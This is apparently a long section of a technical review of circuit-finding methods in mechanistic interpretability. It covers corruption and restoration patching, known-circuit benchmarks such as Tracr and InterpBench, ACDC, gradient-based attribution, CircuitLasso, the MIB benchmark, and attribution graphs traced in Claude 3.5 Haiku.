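| Gate | Normal run | Corrupt one input | Corrupted run | Restore one input |
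|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1, no change | 0 | 1, full recovery |
| AND | 1 | 0, total loss | 0 | 0, no change |
| ADDER | 2 | 1, half lost | 0 | 1, half recovered |

Corrupting reveals the inputs of an AND gate but not those of an OR gate, and restoring does the reverse. The two methods give the same result only for the ADDER.

The difference between the two effects measures interaction, much as it did for pairs of parts in the game-playing network:

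interaction = loss from corrupting the part − gain from restoring it

This interaction is −1 for OR, +1 for AND and 0 for ADDER. Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated it for every head in GPT-2 small. Restoring name mover 9.9 in an ABC run raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting it in a normal run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest drop. Its interaction is therefore about −2.28, as we would expect for a head with backups.

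The nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads show the opposite pattern. All nine rank among the top 26 heads by the damage from corrupting them, but restoring any one of them has almost no effect. One reason is that the ABC prompt doesn't contain the word "Mary", so the name movers can't copy it even with the right signal about which name to avoid.

In GPT-2 small, the rankings from the two directions correlated at 0.51 with ABC prompts and 0.92 with swapped names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with ABC prompts was only 0.15. A head's rank therefore depends on both the direction and the comparison prompt.

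### Telling the gates apart

In 2025, Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used the two directions together to identify which kind of gate joins the connections into a component. They search for a circuit twice, once by corrupting and once by restoring, and then compare the results:

- connections that appear only when corrupting belong to AND gates
- connections that appear only when restoring belong to OR gates
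- connections that appear in both searches belong to ADDER gates

Most automated searches only corrupt parts of the network, so they miss all or part of an OR gate. If a search tests an OR gate's two inputs one by one and permanently removes any that make no difference, it removes the first because the second is enough. The second is then essential, so the search keeps it. Testing them in the other order would keep the first input instead, and the result would look like a different circuit.

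This also explains why a faithful circuit can be incomplete. A circuit can reproduce the behaviour with only one input to each OR gate, provided it has every input to its AND and ADDER gates. Disabling the behaviour requires removing every input to the OR and ADDER gates, but only one input to each AND gate. Chen and colleagues define completeness by this removal test, which is simpler than Wang and colleagues' comparison over many damaged versions.

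They applied the idea to three existing search methods, using GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task and two other tasks, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. At equal size, removing a circuit found with both directions damaged performance more than removing one found by corrupting alone, though the circuits were about equally faithful. Circuits found with both directions also varied less between repeated searches. For one method, with 1,000-connection circuits on the Mary-and-John task, using both directions reduced the average difference between two circuits by about 90 connections.

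To check the labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one did about as much damage as removing two for AND gates, little damage for OR gates, and clearly less damage than removing two for ADDER gates. These results fit the labels, but they are weak confirmation because similar interventions produced the labels. A more interesting result is that OR gates mostly joined heads from the same functional group in Wang and colleagues' circuit, while AND gates tended to join heads from different groups, even though the search did not use those groups.

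The labels depend on where the searches stop. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, some ADDER connections appear in only one list and are mislabeled. Chen and colleagues deal with this by giving both circuits the same number of connections, which is a practical rule, not a measured fact about the network. The proportions of the three gates also changed with the search method, so they can't be read as properties of GPT-2.

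Some gates don't fit the scheme. Chen and colleagues mention XOR. Another example is a component that needs any two of its three inputs. Corrupting one input leaves two, which is enough, and restoring one input in a corrupted run gives the component only one, which is too few. Neither test would reveal any of the three connections, so an experimenter would have to change two inputs together.

### Scoring heads in groups

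*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) tries to account for such interactions without testing every combination. It starts from a standard puzzle about causes. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it anyway, so her throw seems to make no difference. But her throw does make a difference if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

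The equivalent in a network is to corrupt some heads while pinning some later heads, called witnesses, at their normal values so that they can't compensate. In GPT-2 small, ordinary corruption gave the name movers a score of 0.14 and the backups 0.74, which would suggest that the backups contribute more. With pinned witnesses, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Pinning every later head would give nearly the same direct effect as path patching. Since nobody knows in advance which heads to pin, the method averages over random choices.

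Testing every set of heads would be impossible, so the team built a search algorithm called JuntaLearner:

1. Give every head the same inclusion score.
2. Draw random sets of heads, favouring those with high scores, and corrupt each set as a unit. Pinning witnesses is optional.
3. Raise the scores of heads whose sets reduced the logit difference most.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets. For GPT-2 small, the sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.
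5. Rank the heads by the adjustments recorded along the way.

The team tested the rankings on five tasks in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. "Removal" measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the experimenter corrupts the top-ranked heads. "Specificity" subtracts the damage this does to other tasks. All scores have a maximum of 1 and give extra weight to small circuits.

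| Method | Removal | Circuit faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Corrupting one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| MAttr, trained to preserve the behaviour | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG, a gradient-based estimate | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner barely beats corrupting heads one at a time. The tuned version has a clearer lead, especially on specificity, but the team chose its settings using the same scores the table reports. A more practical advantage is speed on large models. On the slowest task for Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for testing every head separately. It was slower than separate testing on the two smaller models.

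Starting with large sets improved all three scores in every model, which supports the idea that heads should be tested in groups. Pinning all the eligible heads as witnesses lowered every score on GPT-2 small and Llama, and on Qwen3 it improved specificity but lowered the other two. The standard setting for each model therefore pins nothing, even though pinning had moved the name movers back above their backups in the ranking. The tests may partly explain the lower scores. They let all the remaining heads respond after a removal, so a ranking that leaves out the backups will score badly even if it correctly identifies the heads that perform the task in the intact model.

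## Automated circuit search tested on networks with known answers

Researchers can't check a ranking of GPT-2's attention heads against a known answer, because the best available reference is a circuit that people worked out with the same kinds of experiment. For a firmer test, some researchers build networks that contain a circuit they chose, either by writing the weights directly or by training a network until it computes its answers using that circuit.

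### Writing the weights from a program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. Some instructions compute a value for each token separately, which an MLP layer can do. Others select certain tokens for each token and average a value over them, which an attention head can do.

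One example program computes, at each token, the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", it works like this:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node per instruction.
2. List the values that each variable can take.
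3. Turn each instruction into an MLP block or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts.
4. Assign these parts to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Give each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable uses.
6. Convert the result into weight matrices.

In the compiled network, an MLP layer computes the first row of the table and an attention head in the next layer computes the second. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input and two hold these results. The true circuit is therefore one MLP layer connected to one head.

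Tracr networks are unrealistically easy to analyse because each variable has its own dimensions. Trained networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap (superposition). Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, report that most weights and activations in a Tracr network are also zero. Zeroing a component that already outputs zero changes nothing, so the test is easy for methods that ablate with zeros. Tracr also leaves out the normalisation step, one of the suspected causes of self-repair in GPT-2. Lindner and colleagues tried compressing the variables into fewer dimensions to make them overlap, but components that were completely zero stay zero.

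### Training a network to contain a circuit

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to contain known circuits. Of these circuits, 85 come from Tracr programs and one is a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit. The researchers paired each component of a circuit with a component of the transformer being trained. During training, they replaced the activations of both components in a pair with activations from another input, and penalised the transformer if its output differed from the circuit's.

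A network can satisfy this penalty even when nodes outside the intended circuit affect its output. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network that should compute 3x + 2 in one of its three nodes. Suppose the first node outputs 3x + 2, the second outputs x, the third outputs −x, and the network adds them up. The total is right, and if we patch the first node with its value from another input, the total is right for that input. But patching only the second or third node would change the output, because x and −x would no longer cancel. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a second penalty for any change in output when they patch a node outside the circuit. They trained their 16 main networks until every validation example passed both tests.

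The weights of these networks look much more like those of normally trained networks than Tracr's do. When experimenters removed the components that a search method had rejected, the accuracy of these networks was also more correlated with that of a normally trained network than Tracr's was, consistently across 11 tasks.

InterpBench is still an easy test, for three reasons. Each network performs only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition. Training makes everything outside the circuit inert, unlike in GPT-2, where corrupting the 118 heads outside the Mary-and-John circuit reduced the logit difference considerably. Training also discourages backup components, because the network has to fail exactly as the circuit would when a component is patched, so a method can do well on InterpBench without being able to handle self-repair.

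### Removing connections one by one

ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), automates the kind of search that Wang and colleagues did by hand. It works backwards from the output:

1. Draw the network as a graph of attention heads and MLP layers, with every possible connection.
2. Take a connection into the output, and replace what it carries with the value from a corrupted prompt.
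3. Measure how much the network's output changes.
4. If the change is below a threshold, delete the connection permanently. Otherwise keep it.
5. Test the remaining connections in the same way, moving back towards the input.

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), step 3 usually uses the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

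*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares ACDC to constraint-based causal discovery. The PC algorithm, a standard example, starts with every pair of variables connected and deletes a connection when a statistical test finds the two variables independent given some of the others. In both methods, an early mistake can lead to more mistakes, because each deletion affects later tests. ACDC has the advantage of intervening on the network, whose code already gives the direction of every connection.

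The main drawback is that each test requires running the network again. Testing GPT-3's layer-to-layer connections alone could take 18,336 runs for every pair of prompts.

The 2023 paper reports that ACDC recovered most of a circuit previously found by hand, and the whole circuit in toy models when it replaced activations with zeros. The 2026 overview says ACDC rediscovered complete circuits in language models, which is a stronger claim. Networks with known circuits also made it easier to compare methods. On InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC clearly beat a version of subnetwork probing, which learns which components to switch off (p ≈ 0.0004). The original comparison, on circuits found by hand, was much less clear.

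### Estimating effects from gradients

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every component without patching each one. It uses the gradient, which measures how quickly the output score changes when an activation moves slightly from its current value:

estimated effect = (replacement activation − original activation) × gradient

One run on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so the number of passes doesn't depend on how many components the network has. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to the connections between components.

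The formula assumes that the output changes in a straight line between the two activations. Suppose a unit passes on its input a, but never outputs more than 2. If a is originally 5 and we replace it with 0, the output falls from 2 to 0, so the true effect is −2. But at 5 the unit is saturated, so a small change in a doesn't affect the output. The gradient is therefore 0, and the estimated effect is (0 − 5) × 0 = 0.

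EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two values:

| Value of a | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The average is 0.4, so the estimate is (0 − 5) × 0.4 = −2, which is correct.

One version of EAP-IG blends the two prompts' input vectors and runs the whole network at each point. The other, slower version blends activations inside the network, one layer at a time. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, used five points. With five points and a 12-layer model, the first version needs about 5 passes per prompt pair and the second about 60. With blended inputs, an internal activation needn't move in a straight line between its two values, so the estimate is generally not exact even with many points.

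Relevance patching, from *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), instead changes the backward pass. It replaces the gradient with a coefficient from a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation, which treats several changing quantities as constants, including attention weights, the scale used in normalisation, and the factor by which a unit multiplies its input. Our saturated unit turns 5 into 2, so its factor is 0.4 and the estimate is again −2, without any intermediate points.

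The shortcut works less well for other replacements:

| Replacement | True effect | Plain gradient | Averaged gradient | RelP's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 becomes 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 0 becomes 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 becomes 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

On real networks, RelP often approximates exact patching much better than plain attribution patching does. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 Mary-and-John prompt pairs in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. In a separate test on matching verbs to their subjects, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those found by integrated gradients with ten steps. However, RelP requires someone to choose suitable rules for each type of layer.

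These correlations show that RelP approximates exact patching, not that it finds the true circuit. Even exact patching, done one component at a time, would miss components that have backups.

### Regression without interventions

CircuitLasso, the method that Yin and colleagues propose, doesn't patch the network or compute gradients through it. It records activations on many prompts and tries to predict each later activation from the earlier ones. For a later activation xⱼ, it chooses the coefficients aᵢⱼ that make this quantity as small as possible:

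sum over prompts of (xⱼ − sum of aᵢⱼxᵢ)² + λ × sum of |aᵢⱼ|

The first part rewards accurate predictions. The second is the lasso penalty, which pushes weak coefficients to zero, as the sparsity penalty did in inspre. Each remaining coefficient counts as a connection from i to j. Unlike inspre, which started with measured responses to perturbations, CircuitLasso uses only correlations between activations. The experimenter still varies the input deliberately, because the prompts include the corrupted ones that EAP-IG would use.

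The order of the layers determines the direction of each connection. In the first example in this report, passive data could not distinguish X → Y → Z from X ← Y ← Z or X ← Y → Z. If the network computes X in layer 1, Y in layer 2 and Z in layer 3, only the first graph is possible. CircuitLasso enforces this order by fixing at zero every coefficient from a later location to an earlier one.

Knowing the order doesn't rule out hidden common causes. If heads in layers 5 and 9 both read the output of an early head that the analyst didn't record, the regression will connect them. The residual stream makes this likely, because it carries every earlier layer's output forward, whether or not the analyst recorded it.

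A less familiar problem is that activations are deterministic once the prompt is fixed, whereas the usual methods of causal discovery rely on each variable having some random variation of its own. Suppose that Y = 2X and Z = 3Y on every prompt. Once we know Y, X tells us nothing more about Z, which correctly suggests that X has no direct effect on Z. But Y also adds nothing once we know X, because X determines Y exactly. Together, the tests suggest that neither variable acts directly on Z, even though both predict it perfectly.

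No causal graph produces exactly this pattern. Although no effects cancel here, the pattern violates the general form of the no-cancellation assumption, which is that variables are independent only where the graph implies it. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post about explanations of a toy network, makes the general point that no graph over a network's activations can satisfy the assumption.

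Because Y = 2X, the equations Z = 3Y, Z = 6X and Z = 3X + 1.5Y all fit the data perfectly. The penalty is also the same for all three, because CircuitLasso first rescales the predictors to the same size, which makes X and Y identical. An intervention that clamped Y and varied X would show that Z = 3Y is the right equation, because Z would not change. Real activations are rarely exact copies of each other, but the choice between two highly correlated predictors can still be fragile.

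Yin and colleagues accept that the usual guarantees don't apply. They attribute the regression's errors to approximating a nonlinear network with a linear model, and claim only to recover which components depend on which others. They also argue that the penalty makes the result conservative by removing weak dependencies, whatever their origin, but this doesn't help when a shared input causes a strong correlation.

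### Accuracy and speed on InterpBench

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on the 16 main InterpBench networks and the Mary-and-John network. The accuracy figures below are averages over the 16 InterpBench networks, and the running times include all 17 networks.

| Method | False connections | Missed connections | Precision | Recall | Seconds per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.85 | 2.23 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 33.7 |
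| EAP-IG | 0.54 | 1.65 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 49.1 |
| CircuitLasso | 0.44 | 1.90 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 16.3 |

CircuitLasso was three times as fast as EAP-IG, and Yin and colleagues describe the two as comparable in accuracy. The two methods averaged the same number of errors on 12 of the 16 networks, and CircuitLasso made more errors on the other four. CircuitLasso reported fewer false connections, but its precision was lower because it found no connections in at least two networks, which counts as a precision of zero.

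Neither method is very accurate in absolute terms. The 16 circuits have 3.3 connections on average, so predicting no connections at all would give 3.3 errors per network. EAP-IG made about 2.2, CircuitLasso 2.3 and EAP 3.1. Judging from the averages over all 17 networks, EAP-IG and CircuitLasso each made about 16 errors on the Mary-and-John network. A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso made slightly fewer errors overall than EAP-IG, but took 3.7 times as long as the linear version.

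The speed matters more when the components are features instead of heads. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The one that Yin and colleagues used for GPT-2 small has 32,768 features per layer, so there are more than a billion possible connections between two neighbouring layers, far too many to test one by one.

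Yin and colleagues fitted CircuitLasso to these features on 8,551 sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One inferred path connects a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to a feature for words ending in "-self" in layer 12. They call this a spurious correlation, probably because the two occur together in the data, as in "He said that himself was hungry". The method may be especially prone to such errors because it averages each feature over the whole sentence, so features that respond to different words can appear related.

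They also used the regression to find features that predict a person's profession from a biography, then removed those related to gender. On Gemma-2-9B, this took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for an intervention-based method, and accuracy was similar or slightly better. The experiment used features from a single layer, so it didn't test whether the inferred connections between layers were right.

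### A benchmark for ordinary language models

Most of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) uses language models whose true circuits nobody knows. Mueller, Geiger and their team chose GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are the Mary-and-John task, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. Each prompt comes with fixed corrupted versions, so every method is tested on the same contrasts.

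For a circuit C and the full model M, the benchmark defines circuit faithfulness as

f = (score of C − score with everything corrupted) / (score of M − score with everything corrupted)

Suppose the score, a logit difference, is 4 for the full model and −4 when everything is corrupted. A circuit that scores 2 has a faithfulness of 6/8 = 0.75, and one that scores 6 has a faithfulness of 10/8 = 1.25.

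A method produces circuits containing from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and the benchmark combines the results into two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. It rewards circuits that favour the right answer, including those that favour it more strongly than the full model does. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between this curve and 1. It penalises circuits for doing either better or worse than the full model, so 0 is the best score.

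Both measures give little weight to small circuits because they plot size on a linear scale, where circuits with less than 1% of the connections account for less than 1% of the area. If a method's circuits reproduced none of the model's behavior at sizes up to 1% but matched it perfectly from 2% upward, the method's CMD would be about 0.014, close to the best scores in the benchmark.

Mueller and colleagues also trained one InterpBench-style network with a known Mary-and-John circuit, which allows a direct comparison between finding the true connections and scoring well without them:

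| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, replacing with averages | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| EAP, replacing with corrupted activations | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

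Information flow routes, a method that uses no interventions, connects two components when one's output closely resembles the other's input. It did as well as EAP-IG with blended inputs on the known circuit, but far worse on the other two models. Exact patching had the best score on GPT-2, but did worse than random scores at identifying the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching suffered because it was so slow that they had to use fewer examples, and because it tests each connection separately. Here a good CMD didn't guarantee that a method could find the right connections, although one artificial network can't establish how the two kinds of score relate in general.

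A high score means that a method's circuits reproduce the model's behaviour when corrupted activations replace everything outside the circuit. The score depends partly on whether the search and the evaluation use the same replacement. EAP did much better on GPT-2 when it also used corrupted activations than when it used averages. A circuit with a high score may not be the only one that would work. In *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, one set of components scored best, but versions with different connections between those components all scored the same.

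Mueller and colleagues concluded that EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average. But in the October 2026 study of head rankings, which used different tests, corrupting one head at a time did better than EAP-IG.

### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for an open contest in 2025, scored on prompts that the entrants couldn't see. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits:

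- One team averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and edge pruning, which learns which connections to remove.
- Another started with EAP-IG scores and discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the training data. It then chose a mix of helpful and influential connections.
- The third scored whole paths from input to output instead of single connections.

The first two entries had the best overall results, but on different measures:

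| Method | CMD, GPT-2 names | CPR, GPT-2 names | CMD, Llama multiple choice | CPR, Llama multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.14 | 1.05 |
| Averaged scores | 0.03 | 2.43 | not entered | not entered |
| Stable connections | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.45 | 1.22 |

The path method had a CMD of 0.02 on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5. Arad and colleagues say there was "no clear winner". They didn't compare running times, and many combinations of model and task had no entries.

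A CPR of 2.43 means that, by the benchmark's measure, the circuits favoured the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did, averaged over circuit sizes. A circuit can do this most easily by leaving out components that push the output away from the right answer, such as GPT-2's negative name movers. Such a circuit may be useful for finding what helps the model, but it is a poor description of everything the model does.

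### Finding the carry

The second half of the benchmark tests what a component represents as well as whether it matters. The test is the one that distinguished a transistor carrying a digit from one that only powers the adder, now applied to language models. For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a 1 into the tens, while adding 30 and 47 does not. If an experimenter finds the activations that represent the carry and replaces their values in 17 + 25 with those from 30 + 47, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

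Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions in the activations to swap so that the model gives the predicted answers. For the carry in Llama-3.1, the swaps gave the predicted answer 54% of the time on average across layers, and 65% at the best layer. Results for Gemma-2 were no better than chance. The model may not handle the carry as a separate step, or the method may have looked in the wrong place. DAS did better on the multiple-choice task, where it often located the position of the correct answer and its letter. Features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than the individual dimensions of the activations.

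The only team to enter this half of the contest added nonlinear functions to DAS. On questions about cities, the simpler version of its method raised average accuracy in Llama-3.1 from 75% to 84% for continent, from 58% to 70% for country, and from 63% to 72% for language. Arad and colleagues are cautious about these gains, because a flexible enough function can find almost any variable, including one that the model doesn't use. They ask for more controls to show that the variable comes from the model and not from the function trained to find it.

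## Attribution graphs read from a replacement model

Distributed alignment search can only look for a variable that somebody has already thought of, such as the carry. Attribution graphs start from features that a second network has learned, and connect them into a diagram of how a language model reached one answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and describe it in *Circuit Tracing*. They calculate the connections from a replacement model, then check them by perturbing the original model.

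### Features in place of neurons

A neuron in a language model typically responds to several unrelated things. Jin and Harrasse, in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, give the example of one neuron that represents both "Japan" and "sadness". The usual explanation is superposition, with each concept spread over many neurons. Larger units, such as attention heads and whole MLP layers, also do unrelated jobs on different texts. Ablating any of these units can remove several things at once, much like a fat-hand intervention.

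The features of a sparse autoencoder describe what a layer's activations contain, but not what the next MLP layer does with them. That layer is nonlinear, so the effect of one feature on a later one depends on which other features are active. A transcoder avoids the problem by learning to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky et al., 2024) used transcoders to trace circuits through MLP layers.

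Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, and can add to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one:

predicted output of layer ℓ = sum over layers k ≤ ℓ of D(k→ℓ) × a(k)

Here a(k) lists the activities of the features that read at layer k, and D(k→ℓ) contains what each of them writes to layer ℓ. A feature is active only if its input exceeds a threshold. Training minimises the prediction error over all layers plus a penalty on active features.

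A cross-layer transcoder's features write to many layers, which makes the graphs simpler because models often repeat and amplify the same information from layer to layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in layer 1.

The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. On average, 88 features were active per token for the research model and 235 for Haiku.

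### From a prompt to a graph

The method works on one prompt at a time:

1. Replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoder, and keep its attention layers. The result is the replacement model.
2. Run the prompt through the original model. Save its attention weights and the scales it uses for normalisation, and treat them as constants.
3. Add an error term to each MLP layer's output, equal to the difference between the original output and the transcoder's prediction. The stand-in now gives exactly the original's output, but only on this prompt.
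4. Calculate the direct effect of each token, active feature and error term on each later feature and on the output.
5. Prune the graph.
6. Label the features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

With the attention weights and scales fixed, everything between two features is addition and multiplication by constants. The input to a feature t is therefore a plain sum over its sources s, apart from any error terms and tokens, which enter the same sum:

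input to t = sum of (activity of s × weight from s to t)

Each term is one arrow in the graph. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives input from a "Texas" feature with an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5, and from a "say a capital" feature with an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.4. If an error term adds 0.8, the total input to "say Austin" is 2 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 4. The two features supply 80% of that input, and the other 20% comes from something the transcoder did not capture.

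These weights are direct effects, like the entries of B in the three-variable ring, but they come from the transcoder and the frozen attention layers instead of from measured responses. To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues also need each feature's influence on the answer over all paths. They take the absolute value of every arrow, rescale the arrows so that those entering any one feature add up to 1, and put the results in a matrix A. The influence over all paths is then

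A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

This is the same kind of series that gave the response to a push in the ring. Because the influence score uses absolute values, two paths that cancel exactly still get a high score. This is useful for pruning because both paths belong to the mechanism, but the score can't predict the net effect.

The default pruning setting keeps the features that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and arrows about 500-fold. For one acronym prompt, the default setting still left 55 nodes, and a looser setting left 236.

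### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer, or it might first work out that the state is Texas.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. Both routes lead to "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps and uses the shortcut at the same time.

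They then tested each group of features in Claude itself, having fixed the labels and groups beforehand. They suppressed a group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity:

- Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital". The model named other state capitals.
- Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged.
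- Suppressing "say a capital" made the model answer with something other than a capital.

They also took the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland and activated them in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the "Texas" features. The model then answered "Sacramento". Some swaps with places that aren't US states also worked but needed a stronger intervention.

Interventions on arithmetic gave less consistent results. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features track the last digits and others track the approximate size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, and the answer changed from 95 to 98, as though the model had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91.

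### How much the interventions prove

Some of these results were almost certain in advance. Each feature writes to several layers, so the experimenters calculate the altered MLP outputs once, clamp them over a range of layers, and let only the later layers respond. Attention weights stay frozen. Suppose that in the graph A excites B, B excites C, and C makes a certain word more likely. Suppressing A will almost automatically weaken B, because B's input is a fixed sum that includes A's contribution. The experiment therefore tests the graph mainly by whether C weakens and the word becomes less likely.

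The fact that suppressing "Dallas" weakens "Texas" is therefore poor evidence for the graph. The switch to "Sacramento" is much better evidence, and Lindsey and colleagues also regard effects on the model's answers as the most important check. Even so, the tests are lenient, because Ameisen and colleagues usually chose the range of layers with the largest effect and often had to push features far below zero to change the answer.

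They also made broader comparisons between the stand-in and the original:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Most likely next token, replacement model without error terms (18-layer model) | same as the original on 50% of prompts |
| Average error in predicted MLP outputs | 11.5% for the 18-layer model, 21.7% for Haiku |
| Influence of one feature on another in the graph, against the effect of ablating it in the original | rank correlation of 0.72 over 20 prompts |
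| Direction of the change one layer after a perturbation | cosine similarity of about 0.8 |
| Prompts for which the graph gave satisfying insight | about a quarter |

The 50% figure comes from a deliberately difficult set of prompts, which the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The 0.72 correlation covers only the size of the effects, because the influence scores ignore signs.

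Cosine similarity is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, so 0.8 is a reasonable match. But that figure is for the layer immediately after the perturbation, and agreement gets much worse in later layers, especially on the size of the change. Larger transcoders predicted the MLP outputs better but did slightly worse on this test. As with the networks fitted to brain activity, a closer fit to undisturbed data didn't guarantee better predictions of what perturbations would do.

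The figure of a quarter is an estimate by Lindsey and colleagues, who say it is difficult to quantify. Their published examples are successful cases.

### What the graph leaves out

The largest gap in the graphs is that they don't explain attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model will predict "Sally". The graph has arrows from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed an earlier "Aunt". Wang and colleagues could investigate this kind of cause in GPT-2 by path patching into the name movers' queries. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the token after "(B)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The interventions can't fill this gap, since they freeze attention too.

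Inactive features can also matter, but the graph includes only active ones. In Claude, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. When someone asks about Michael Jordan, the model answers partly because the "can't answer" features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". An analyst who doesn't know which comparison to make has tens of millions of inactive features to choose from.

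Error terms have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to one stops there. Claude refused a scrambled request for malware, but nobody could trace what had activated its refusal features, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The transcoder is probably least accurate on unusual prompts like this one.

Each graph also describes only a single prompt. Researchers can calculate a fixed set of weights between features that applies to every prompt, but many of these weights have no effect because they connect features that are never active together. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, this was true even of a significant share of the strongest positive weights.

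### Another route to the same output

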